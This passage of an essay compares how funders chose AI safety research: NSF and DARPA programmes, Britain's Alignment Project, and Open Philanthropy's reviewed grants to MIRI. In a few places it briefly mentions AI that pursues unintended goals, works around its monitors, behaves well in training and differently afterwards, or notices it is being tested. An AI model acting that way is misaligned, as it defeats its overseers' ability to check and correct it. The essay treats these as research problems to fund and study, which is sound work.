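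### From proposal to decision at the NSF

For its safety programme, the NSF accepted proposals only from American universities and from nonprofits with a direct role in research or education. MIRI could probably have applied as a nonprofit, but an independent researcher needed a host, as in the Future of Life Institute's competition. Every applicant had to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages, because there was no short first stage. Staff would return a proposal without review if it lacked any of four required sections.

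A programme officer then picks the reviewers, usually three to ten experts in the proposal's fields from outside the agency. Applicants may suggest reviewers and name people they would rather avoid. Some reviewers work alone and others meet as a panel. The officer has to avoid conflicts of interest, which is much harder in a tiny field like agent foundations, where most experts have probably worked together or competed for the same grants. An officer might have to send such a proposal to logicians, who could check the proofs but would have no particular insight into whether the proofs matter for AI safety.

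NSF reviewers rate every proposal on two criteria, and it must meet both. Intellectual merit is the potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts are the potential benefits to society. For each criterion, reviewers consider how original the ideas are, whether the plan is sound and includes a way to assess success, how well qualified the applicants are, and whether they have enough resources. An applicant's publication record can therefore count, but only as part of their qualifications, which are one of several considerations.

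The NSF's broader impacts criterion ought to help safety researchers, since preventing a catastrophe would be a very large benefit. But the NSF's examples also include better science teaching, a larger technical workforce and wider participation in science, which reviewers can judge more easily than a small change in the chance of disaster. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes a funded project that combined a new formal language for stating safety requirements with school outreach and mentoring for students from underrepresented groups. A university can offer such activities more easily than a small independent group of theorists can, however important the group's research.

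The reviewers only advise. Each writes a rating and comments, which the programme officer considers before recommending an award or a rejection to a division director. An officer who likes an unusual proposal can therefore recommend it despite mixed reviews, though the director will look at the recommendation. The NSF aims to decide within six months.

The NSF sends rejected applicants an explanation of the decision and the full text of their reviews, without the reviewers' names, which is more than most private funders offer. A theorist can therefore find out whether the reviewers objected to the argument or only to the lack of experiments. Outsiders can't find this out because the NSF treats reviews as confidential.

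### What the NSF meant by safety

The NSF planned to spend $20 million on making learning-enabled systems safe. These are systems with parts that learn from data, such as a car that recognises pedestrians with a neural network. The NSF planned to award about nine grants in each of two rounds, with up to five worth as much as $800,000 over three years and up to four worth as much as $1.5 million over four years.

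The NSF's examples of safety included reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare events and safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings. It also wanted to prevent failures that are hard to notice, such as reporting high confidence without justification and "competently achieving unintended objectives". The second is the main worry of much alignment research and is unusual in a general call for computer scientists.

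Applicants had to explain in plain English what "safe" meant for the whole system and what assumptions about its surroundings its safety depended on. They also needed a technique for determining how far the system met this standard, and a plan for validating the technique.

For a drone that has to fly indoors without hitting the ceiling, the applicants might define safety as staying at least 20 centimetres below it, and assume that draughts never exceed a certain speed and that the height sensor is accurate to within 5 centimetres. They might then prove that the learned controller keeps the drone low enough under those assumptions, and fly a small drone in a laboratory to check that it does so in practice. A reviewer can challenge any of these steps, including the choice of 20 centimetres.

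The NSF accepted mathematical proof as evidence of safety, but it limited the room for pure theory by requiring all applicants to plan for validation through simulation, prototypes and real systems, even if only small ones. The larger projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

The NSF excluded three kinds of project: applying existing machine learning without considering safety, improving safety only as a side effect of better accuracy, and protecting systems against adversaries. The last exclusion ruled out much of the adversarial robustness research that Open Philanthropy was funding elsewhere. The NSF didn't exclude agent foundations by name, but applicants had to describe their system's learned components, and Critch's programs that cooperate by finding proofs about one another have none.

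### The first eleven projects

The NSF spent $10.9 million on 11 projects in the first round, an average of about $990,000 each.

| Main subject | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems | 6 | A monitor that steps in when a self-driving car or home robot is about to do something unsafe (Princeton); stress tests for power systems (Virginia Tech and Berkeley) |
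| Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees | 2 | Learning by trial and error within precise mathematical limits (Pennsylvania) |
| Generative AI | 2 | Checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT (Harvard); algorithms that assess and enforce safety constraints on AI output (UCLA and Illinois) |
| Recognising unfamiliar data | 1 | Algorithms that detect inputs unlike the training data (Wisconsin) |

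These categories overlap, since the Pennsylvania reinforcement learning project also involves robotics. But only two of the 11 projects are mainly about the kind of AI that most forum-native research addresses.

Many of the others draw on control theory, the study of how to keep a changing system such as an aircraft within bounds. There, safety often means choosing a set of acceptable states and showing that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. For the drone, the set is roughly the space more than 20 centimetres below the ceiling.

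This method requires somebody to write down S, but forum-native research often concerns cases where nobody knows how to do that. For example, nobody can yet list the internal states in which a language model is honest with its overseers. Forum writers also worry about AI that understands its monitors and works around them. A drone's controller doesn't work around its height sensor, so a method can be excellent for drones and still fail badly on such an AI.

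Harvard's project comes closest to these concerns. Its title refers to the safety of generative AI in the "near and long term", and it seeks theoretical assurances that systems will not stray from their intended behaviour. The Wisconsin project could also help, because an AI that behaves well in training but pursues other aims afterwards must be reacting in some way to a change in its circumstances. However, detecting a change in the data is only a small part of finding out whether an AI's aims have changed.

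The programme did support research that ordinary machine-learning reviewers would have trouble judging. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that the NSF's grantees attended, says that most of the grantees came from control theory, formal methods and cyber-physical systems (machines run by software). These fields have their own experts, and formal methods also has contests in which teams compete every year to verify neural networks on shared benchmarks. One well-known benchmark consists of networks designed to keep drones from colliding with other aircraft.

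So the programme weakened machine learning's advantage at least a little, but this mostly benefited other established disciplines. Without the rejected proposals, it is unclear whether the panels preferred those disciplines. Control theorists may simply have submitted most of the applications, since the NSF had described almost exactly what they do.

### What the private money changed

Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million to regrant through the programme. If this was the only private money, private funders provided a quarter of the planned budget, enough for about five projects of average size.

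Although its partners contributed money, the NSF still reviewed the proposals and made the decisions itself. The partners could observe the reviews and read the reviewers' comments with the names removed, and they received information from the grantees' reports. Their employees couldn't take part in a proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

The partners probably had more influence over the topic. The NSF described the programme as building on the joint goals of all three organisations. Two of the programme's topics, unintended objectives and reverse-engineering trained models to find hidden faults, closely resemble parts of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. But *Science of Safe AI* gives the safety of robots and other autonomous systems as the reason the programme began, and the NSF might have run something similar without a partner.

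Open Philanthropy thus seems to have helped add alignment researchers' concerns to a list that also included control theorists' concerns. Applicants to the call then decided which concerns to address, and reviewers from the same fields chose among the applicants. A donor who cares mainly about one item on a broad list needs either a say in the awards or a budget reserved for that item, and Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have had either.

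The donor may have preferred not to have a vote in the agency's funding decisions. An agency that gives a donor a vote can no longer tell critics that its choices are independent, and a donor who wants safety research to become respectable has a reason to protect that independence.

### From the second round to AI Forge

The NSF doesn't appear to have published a list of the second round's winners, but university and project pages identify some that were not among the first 11. Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois received $800,000 to monitor, improve and certify foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots (Adams, 2024, *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*). Another project combines two ways of learning to act, one with an explicit model of the surroundings and one without (CPS-VO, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based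 and Model-free Learning Approaches*). Two projects are too few to tell whether the programme was moving towards language models.

The programme's grantees discussed broadening its scope when they met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, a notice from the host, Penn Engineering's ASSET Center, listed this as one purpose of the day. The organiser, Rajeev Alur, also invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language processing. One of the four working groups dealt with attacks on AI and defences against them, although the NSF had excluded that subject two years earlier. Participants also wanted to know whether AI systems that reason at length are easier or harder to attack, and how groups of AI agents might mislead one another.

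*Science of Safe AI* argues that safety research suits publicly funded universities because companies find it hard to make money from it. The participants wanted a research programme that would bring together people who study how humans use AI, machine-learning theorists, builders of foundation models and specialists in formal verification. All four groups have established academic careers. The wider programme would have been easier for language-model researchers to enter, but a theorist of idealised agents would still have needed a sympathetic reviewer from one of those groups.

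The NSF had announced only two rounds from the start, so its archiving of the programme doesn't prove that it lost interest in safety.

The NSF's next plan in the area, AI Forge, is a joint programme with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for ambitious research. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped agree on its 15 research challenges at a workshop in January 2026. The challenges cover interpretability, robustness against attackers, and control, which here means getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. NSF staff and their partners plan to revisit them every six months.

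Some of these challenges are surprisingly close to what people discuss on the Alignment Forum. DARPA wants secure environments designed for AI agents that may have learned goals their operators didn't intend, and tests that still work when an agent realises it is being tested. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems mentioned unintended objectives in a single phrase, whereas AI Forge has whole challenges about them.

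The form of the research is much less open. DARPA wants interpretability methods that perform well on "mission-relevant benchmarks", and tools that military staff can use. Projects will cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more and last up to one year, according to DARPA's request for information. A team can build and test a monitor for AI agents in that time, but a theorist could easily spend the whole year looking for the right definition of a goal. One challenge is to create provably secure environments, so specialists in formal methods have an opening if they can work quickly.

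Universities had to lead the research, and each had to submit a single response approved by a senior official such as the provost. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* told staff that they couldn't respond individually, and asked them for evidence of expertise, infrastructure and past performance to include in the university's response. So an administrator who knew little about AI safety could decide whose work DARPA heard about. Someone reposted DARPA's letter on LessWrong as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, but most readers without a university post couldn't respond.

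DARPA received nearly 130 responses. It plans for a nonprofit to run a forum in which universities, companies and officials choose and manage projects together, after a "Pitch Day" for selected ideas. DARPA had expected to launch the forum in summer 2026, but in October it still described the forum as planned.

### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute started from the problem of alignment and invited any discipline that might help. It asked how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. These questions presuppose that an AI could have bad aims, so a forum-native researcher would not have to argue for that possibility first.

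The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) gave the project's budget as £15 million. The budget later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. *The Alignment Project*, also by the institute, lists 15 partners, among them the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft and ARIA. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some partners also offered computing or investment in start-ups.

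Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* from the AI Security Institute mentions independent researchers, but every applicant had to name an organisation, so someone working alone would have needed to find one or set one up.

On the first form, applicants had 500 words for the problem and their approach, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five earlier "research outputs", for which the institute's examples were publications, patents, preprints and products. Preprints are papers released before peer review, so a researcher with no journal or conference papers could still fill in this part. Applicants could also list a LessWrong post, although they could only guess how reviewers would regard it.

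The institute judged these forms on five criteria:

1. Relevance to the project's aims.
2. Feasibility within the time and budget.
3. Innovation beyond small improvements to existing work.
4. Actionability, which meant clear, tangible outputs and a way for others to use them.
5. A team with the expertise, experience and track record to deliver.

The innovation criterion favours unusual research, but the fourth and fifth criteria work against it. A new theorem could count as a tangible output, but a theorist would have to explain who would use it and how, which is often hard to know before proving it.

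The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It therefore rejected about seven in eight applications at the first stage, before expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals. The published timetable allowed one week for the first stage, so if staff kept to it, they assessed well over 100 applications a day.

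Reading applications that quickly favours familiar work, as Open Philanthropy's 300-word form did. The first sift probably mattered more than the expert panel's review, because it eliminated about 700 applications and the later stage eliminated only 41.

Unusually, the institute gave each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", who could spend four weeks helping it to improve the proposal, its budget and its account of how the research would reduce risk. A mathematician who had never thought about AI safety could learn from the sponsor which version of a result would matter. A different panel then judged the proposal, so sponsors didn't judge proposals they had helped to improve. But sponsors steer applicants, as Mendel does at Coefficient Giving, and may make some proposals more conventional without making them better.

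Each of the institute's partners could also score applications by its own criteria, whereas the NSF had only let its private partners watch. Separate scoring could help an unusual proposal if one enthusiastic partner is enough to get it funded, as at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but could hurt it if most partners have to approve. The guidance doesn't explain how the institute combines the scores.

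### Wider, or only several standards

The awards cover mathematics, economics, cognitive science, learning theory (the study of what a system can reliably learn from a given amount of data) and other fields. The announcement describes three projects, which differ from one another far more than most projects on a machine-learning funder's list.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. This arrangement of a prover and a verifier comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, though the announcement doesn't name the field. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent the arrangement, sits on the advisory board of the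 UK's alignment project with Bengio and Zico Kolter, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to questions such as what an AI system should remember and forget. A designer can erase an AI's memory of an earlier conversation, which an employer can't do to a worker, so economists may find new ways to influence behaviour.

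Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford want to make training more predictable. Their optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, should reach different solutions with known probabilities. If that works on large models, developers might be able to steer training towards an honest network and away from one that only appears honest. The team will test this by experiment.

An ordinary machine-learning reviewer could judge the Stanford project and much of LawZero's, but would struggle with the economics project. By funding all three, the institute widened the range of work. It also did more than the NSF to help people apply unfamiliar methods to the problem of AI with bad aims.

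However, all three teams are led by people who are distinguished in their own fields. Bengio and Goldwasser have both won the Turing Award, the highest in computer science, and the two economists hold named chairs. Institutes tend to advertise their most famous grantees, so the leaders of the other 57 projects may be less distinguished. But a reputation in economics is still an academic reputation, and a funder can use it in the same way as a record at machine-learning conferences. The Alignment Project improved matters for mathematicians and economists by replacing one academic standard with several. It did less for researchers known mainly for their work on a forum, since they have no established reputation in an academic discipline.

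They could still have won grants for their ideas, because some of the institute's own staff work on alignment and can judge an argument posted on a forum directly. Counting how many did would require sorting all 60 grantees by where they had published before.

The institute's payment terms also favour established institutions. It pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on agreed milestones, and makes one payment in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover a researcher's salary until the money arrives, but a new nonprofit with three employees may not be able to. Theorists also have to invent milestones for work in which each step depends on the last.

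When the institute announced the awards, it promised to open another round in the summer. It now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, although it expects to make other academic grants. Economists and mathematicians who lose this funding can return to their old subjects and keep their jobs, but those who stay with alignment may have to persuade a funder with no economists or mathematicians among its reviewers.

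## Reviewing work that few referees can judge: the MIRI grants

The UK AI Security Institute could ask economists and mathematicians about their own subjects, but Open Philanthropy had few outside experts to ask when it considered a large grant to MIRI in 2016. Agent foundations was not a recognised academic subject, and hardly anyone outside MIRI had studied it closely. Open Philanthropy set up an extensive review and then published its reasoning, because it and other donors had found MIRI hard to assess.

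MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It spent years drawing attention to the risks of advanced AI and turned to full-time technical research only in 2013. By 2016 it was spending about $2 million a year, mainly on agent foundations. It had also announced a second research agenda, on machine learning, but had done too little of that work for anyone to review.

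MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results that it considered especially noteworthy from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured the work of newer staff, since a grant would mostly pay for more people like them. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then a researcher at Google Brain. Two of the four read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student gave outside opinions. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda might make AI safer. Staff and advisers then discussed everything at a day-long meeting.

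The advisers were not neutral, since all four had just helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed problems different from MIRI's and much closer to ordinary machine learning. But anyone who had thought enough about AI safety to judge MIRI's agenda probably favoured an agenda of their own.

### Digits of π and programs that rewrite themselves

Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what someone already knows but would take too long to work out. An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) explained it with the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰. Nobody knows this digit, but its value is fixed, so traditional probability theory gives the statement "this digit is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1. A sensible person would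 say about 1 in 10. MIRI wanted a theory that allows this answer and still obeys basic rules, such as that the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1.

Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues worked on the rules. Their method, which they called inductive coherence, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it gets more time to search for proofs. The probabilities are consistent with the logical relations it has already found, so if it has found that two statements can't both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1.

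In a separate paper, Garrabrant and two colleagues studied patterns. They imagined a program that predicts the results of longer and longer computations, so its predictions take longer and longer to check. After seeing enough digits of π, it should give a distant digit the same chance of being 5 as of being 3. Vadim Kosoy's unfinished draft on "optimal predictors" also dealt with logical uncertainty. MIRI was still keeping the fifth result, logical induction, confidential, so it presented that result in person to Dewey and Christiano.

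The remaining paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about self-reference. Suppose a program may replace its own code, but only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version must then be able to check its own replacement in the same way. Gödel proved that a consistent logical system this powerful can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't trust every proof made in its own logic. Fallenstein and Kumar used a tower of slightly different systems, in which each level can justify trusting proofs made in the one below. Each higher level requires assuming that one more set of a certain enormous kind exists. A program that starts with *n* of these assumptions can complete *n* rounds of checking. They built the tower in HOL, a logic used for checking proofs by computer.

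Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, argued that any general AI will have to reason about things it lacks the time to work out, including what its own code will do. He doubted that people could make this reasoning reliable without understanding, at least in principle, how it should work. He used logic because mathematicians already have good tools for it, although MIRI did not expect anyone to build advanced AI out of theorem provers.

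### Difficult work and relevant work

The outside reviewer of the self-reference paper was impressed and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their method on a real self-updating program. Kumar was leading a follow-up project with money from the Future of Life Institute, but progress was slow.

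The two advisers who read this paper also had to judge how much it would help with AI safety. One thought it about as promising as other safety research, including proposals in the Future of Life Institute's competition. The other called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual". This adviser expected future AI to rely mostly on rules of thumb and to use logic only where convenient.

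Inductive coherence got a cooler reception. One outside reviewer objected that the method's running time was doubly exponential. A doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ grows from about 4 billion when *n* is 5 to about 18 billion billion when *n* is 6. Soares replied that existing theories of ideal reasoning can't be computed at all, so even a hopelessly slow method was progress. Another reviewer wanted natural examples in which the method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not, and Soares agreed that the lack of them was a weakness.

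An adviser thought the paper was better written than most conference papers, but doubted that coherence had much to do with safety. An AI system that misses a pattern can still be safe if it accounts for its uncertainty. A system could also be certain of something false when it has to act and still count as coherent, as long as it would correct itself given more time.

The reviews of the paper on delayed results show how much qualified referees can disagree. One outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof. One believed nobody else had studied unlimited delays, while the other cited a 2013 paper that already allowed for them. Both thought the proofs were not rigorous enough. MIRI later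 published clarifications, and Soares admitted that the main proof had been "a bit lax".

Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations. They also concluded, with much less confidence, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks compared with other research they might fund. Their advisers compared the reviewed work with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought that a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. This comparison covers only five results, chosen partly because newer staff had produced them.

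The advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten of those years have passed and deep learning is still the leading approach, so this objection has become stronger. But the advisers agreed less about the agenda's overall value. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects for longer than the others, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

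### What MIRI predicted

Before the reviews came in, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave probabilities that an outside reviewer would consider each paper bad, "meh" or good, but warned that he hadn't thought hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference | 25% | 65% | 10% | The one outside reviewer was impressed |
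| Optimal predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was much impressed |
| Delayed results | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both outside reviewers were critical |

Soares was roughly right about the two papers by Garrabrant's group but too pessimistic about the self-reference paper. He had also said he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, which was too optimistic.

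MIRI also predicted, more boldly, that reviewers with so little time for discussion would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, bad reviews are only weak evidence that it hadn't. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made substantial progress, and that reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if it had and 90% of the time if it hadn't. After bad reviews, the donor's estimate should fall only to 47%.

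However, any group doing poor work could say the same, and MIRI did impress one outsider with the right background, the reviewer of the self-reference paper. The prediction is more convincing for the papers on inductive coherence and delayed results, which MIRI valued mainly for how they fitted together. The simplest ways of following logical rules and of learning patterns had turned out to be incompatible, and this problem led to logical induction. Soares had counted the two papers as a single result, but each outside reviewer assessed only one paper, so none was asked about the combination.

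Soares had also suggested a paper from a mainstream AI conference, and put its chance of a good outside review at over 40%. Open Philanthropy did not include it among the five, possibly because the paper used an idea that Christiano had helped to develop and Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid conflicts of interest.

MIRI disagreed with the review about standards as well as results. Outside reviewers had to judge how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results. Before the review, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, wrote that the ideas that eventually make AI safe will probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hasn't spent years on the problem will think anyone could have come up with them. He also thought that a hard proof is often a sign that researchers are still confused. But many ideas that look easy really are, so a funder needs some other way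 to recognise the important ones.

Soares gave a further reason for expecting poor reviews. MIRI deliberately looked for questions poorly suited to established methods, because it thought academics would eventually answer the others without its help. He wrote that the best results came from picking "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". This may be a sensible use of a small nonprofit, but choosing such neglected questions also makes suitable referees scarce.

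### Half a million dollars

Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $500,000 for one year. To support MIRI's growth fully, it would have given about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Staff thought they could have justified any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year. They chose $500,000 to show that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. They expected to give similar amounts to strong academic applicants.

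MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" but accepted most of the criticisms as reasonable. It thought the importance of the work might be inherently hard to judge from the papers alone, or that it might have explained the papers badly.

Many of the reasons for the grant had little to do with MIRI's papers. Staff credited MIRI with describing in depth, as early as 2001, the problem of giving AI the right values, when very few others paid it much attention. They thought MIRI's pessimism about standard approaches was useful to the field, and they wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. But they worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put mainstream researchers off AI safety, and that its staff had little experience of machine learning.

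Staff admitted that they might have underestimated MIRI's research. If so, they thought their support could be very valuable, since MIRI was likely to attract less money from traditional sources than most other safety research. This argument counts in favour of work that ordinary reviewers don't appreciate, but it is in tension with the staff's approach to renewal. They planned an in-depth reassessment in two years, when MIRI would probably need a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for its research to have the grant renewed. They might also accept impressive results from the machine-learning agenda or some other new benefit.

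A funder can reasonably hold both views, paying for a neglected idea while it learns more and stopping if it learns nothing encouraging. But researchers who need the money have two years to become easier to evaluate, and the quickest way is to do more machine learning. Open Philanthropy had named machine learning work as one way to qualify, though its staff doubted that MIRI would be especially good at it.

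### One admirer in machine learning

Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI sooner than it had expected. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years, intending to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction.

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. For each mathematical statement, traders can buy a share that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price is the statement's current probability. The only condition on the prices is that no trader whose strategy a computer can carry out reasonably quickly may make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

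Suppose the market keeps charging 50 cents for shares in claims that various distant digits of π are 7. A simple trader could sell these shares and wait for someone to compute the digits. About one share in ten would pay out, so the trader would owe an average of 10 cents a share and keep the other 40. To prevent this, the market has to lower the price to about 10 cents, even for digits nobody has computed. Other traders could profit when prices break logical rules, for example when the prices of two contradictory statements add up to more than $1. The same condition therefore makes prices follow both the rules and the patterns that Garrabrant's group had studied separately.

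Garrabrant and his colleagues also gave an algorithm that satisfies the condition, but it is far too slow to use, and the guarantees mostly concern the very long run. So the advisers' main objections to the earlier papers apply to this one too.

According to Open Philanthropy, the favourable reviewer was a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by at least one close adviser and by the machine-learning community generally. Staff had not previously found anyone who fit this description as well and was as excited about MIRI's technical work. They said they would not usually make such a large grant because of one review. Together with what they already liked about MIRI, though, the review made them think there was a much stronger case that its research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. They were still sceptical, given most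 of their advisers' opinions and arguments.

The first grant is good evidence that Open Philanthropy overrode the usual preference for legible research, rather than satisfying it indirectly by relying on an admirer of MIRI whom machine-learning researchers respect. Staff gave MIRI $500,000 after mostly negative reviews, and before they had found that admirer. The second grant didn't depend on experiments or a benchmark either, and staff still gave MIRI credit for being different from other safety researchers.

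It seems more likely that the grant grew because staff treated the new reviewer's standing in machine learning as a proxy for good judgement of MIRI's work. In 2016 Christiano's relative optimism hadn't won MIRI a larger grant, though he had more experience of the subject than the other advisers. The comparison isn't exact, because the new reviewer's praise was probably stronger than his. But staff emphasised the reviewer's standing in machine learning, which is weak evidence that someone can judge a theory of ideal reasoning. The same review would probably have counted for less if a logician or a respected forum writer had written it.

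However, staff also said they gave more because they had made several more AI safety grants by then and worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI. This could have raised the amount even without the review. Most likely, Open Philanthropy's willingness to back unusual research got MIRI its first grant, and the reviewer's reputation helped to more than double its annual support.

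A funder that relies on one admirer also has to consider how many people it asked. If each of ten eminent researchers has a 10% chance of loving a piece of work for personal reasons, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Open Philanthropy didn't report how many researchers had read "Logical Induction" without being impressed. But unusual research tends to divide experts, so a funder that waits for most of them to agree will miss some of it.

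### A committee sets the amount

Open Philanthropy changed its procedure before the next two grants. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations concerned. Members read and discussed material from the grantees, then voted on how to divide a set budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some of the money. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes.

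Averaging gives an enthusiast more influence than a majority vote does. If five members want to give an organisation nothing, nothing, $1 million, $2 million and $7 million, the average is $2 million, though most of them would have refused to go above $1 million. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over consensus to leave room for individual judgement. It said it needed a committee because staff had found it hard to decide how much each organisation should get, and didn't think they understood the grantees well enough to oversee them properly. Staff also warned that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply Open Philanthropy had investigated.

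| Date | Grant to MIRI | Length | How Open Philanthropy set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff judgement after the review of five results |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Staff judgement after praise for logical induction |
| February 2019, increased in November | $2,652,500 | Two years | Average of the committee's votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Average of the committee's votes |

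With a separate $150,000 for a project to retrain people for AI safety, these grants come to about $14.8 million.

Open Philanthropy published no new assessment of MIRI's research with either of the committee's grants. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) says only that Open Philanthropy saw the basic advantages and disadvantages much as before, and Open Philanthropy used the same words in 2020. So the public never learned whether MIRI had produced the "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" that staff had wanted to see by 2018. The committee may have discussed this privately, or may have decided that MIRI was valuable for other reasons.

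The committee also changed whom MIRI was competing with. It set grants for Open Philanthropy's other large grantees in the effective altruism movement, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's members and does no technical research. In 2016 reviewers had compared MIRI's papers with other AI research, whereas the committee compared MIRI as an organisation with others that the committee's members knew well. This probably helped MIRI, because they were already familiar with its ideas and history. The committee would not have considered a theorist without those connections, however good the theory.

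MIRI called the 2020 grant its largest to date. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, it came to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of MIRI's predicted budget for 2020 and 2021. That implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year, more than three times what MIRI spent in 2016.

About $1.46 million of the grant was supposed to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later decided against the partnership, but MIRI still received the full amount because other funders paid Delo's share. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists its own contribution as $6,243,750, which is exactly the total minus Delo's share, so the replacement money seems not to have come from Good Ventures.

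Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022 and moved its work to two of its own grantmaking teams. The 2020 grant appears to be the last it made for MIRI's general support.

### Research that MIRI kept to itself

MIRI had become much harder to evaluate by the time the committee voted. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would no longer share new results by default. This policy covered the whole research programme described in MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), in which agent foundations continued alongside some newer projects. In the newer projects, researchers wrote software to test their intuitions and looked for an alternative to the methods that train today's neural networks. Soares wanted one that people could understand and direct from the start.

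MIRI had been cautious about publication before. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that staff had tried to make sure logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it, although it involved no practical engineering. Soares also gave writing papers low priority. He judged results by "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He admitted that outsiders would mostly have to rely on abstract arguments for this, with few supporting demonstrations, and guessed that most would see no practical use in the work.

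Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI 15 months later, even though it had asked for work that was easier to evaluate. MIRI could still show its work to people it trusted, as it had when it presented logical induction to Dewey and Christiano, and the committee read material that grantees submitted. It is not known how much unpublished research the committee saw.

Smaller donors also kept giving to MIRI. A fundraiser that began four days after the announcement raised $946,981 from 345 people, well above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million (MIRI, 2018). The average gift was about $2,700. MIRI might have raised more if it had kept publishing. Soares said that its finances were already stronger than before, which made the new policy less risky.

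MIRI could raise money for secret research because donors knew its staff and had read their earlier work. A new group with equally good ideas could hardly have done the same. Secrecy removes the pressure to write for machine-learning reviewers, but it makes funders rely more on personal trust, which takes about as long to build as a publication record.

By 2024 MIRI had turned towards policy and public outreach, as *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) explains. One reader welcomed the change, because technical research seemed unlikely to succeed in time, but wondered whether people hired for technical ability would have the right skills. It is hard to tell how the change affected MIRI's income. Open Philanthropy's last general grant came four years earlier, so the turn to policy can't be why the grants stopped. Anyone considering whether to fund MIRI must now judge its influence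 on governments and the public, and a specialist in logic is no better placed to do that than anyone else.

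## Letting one director choose: ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

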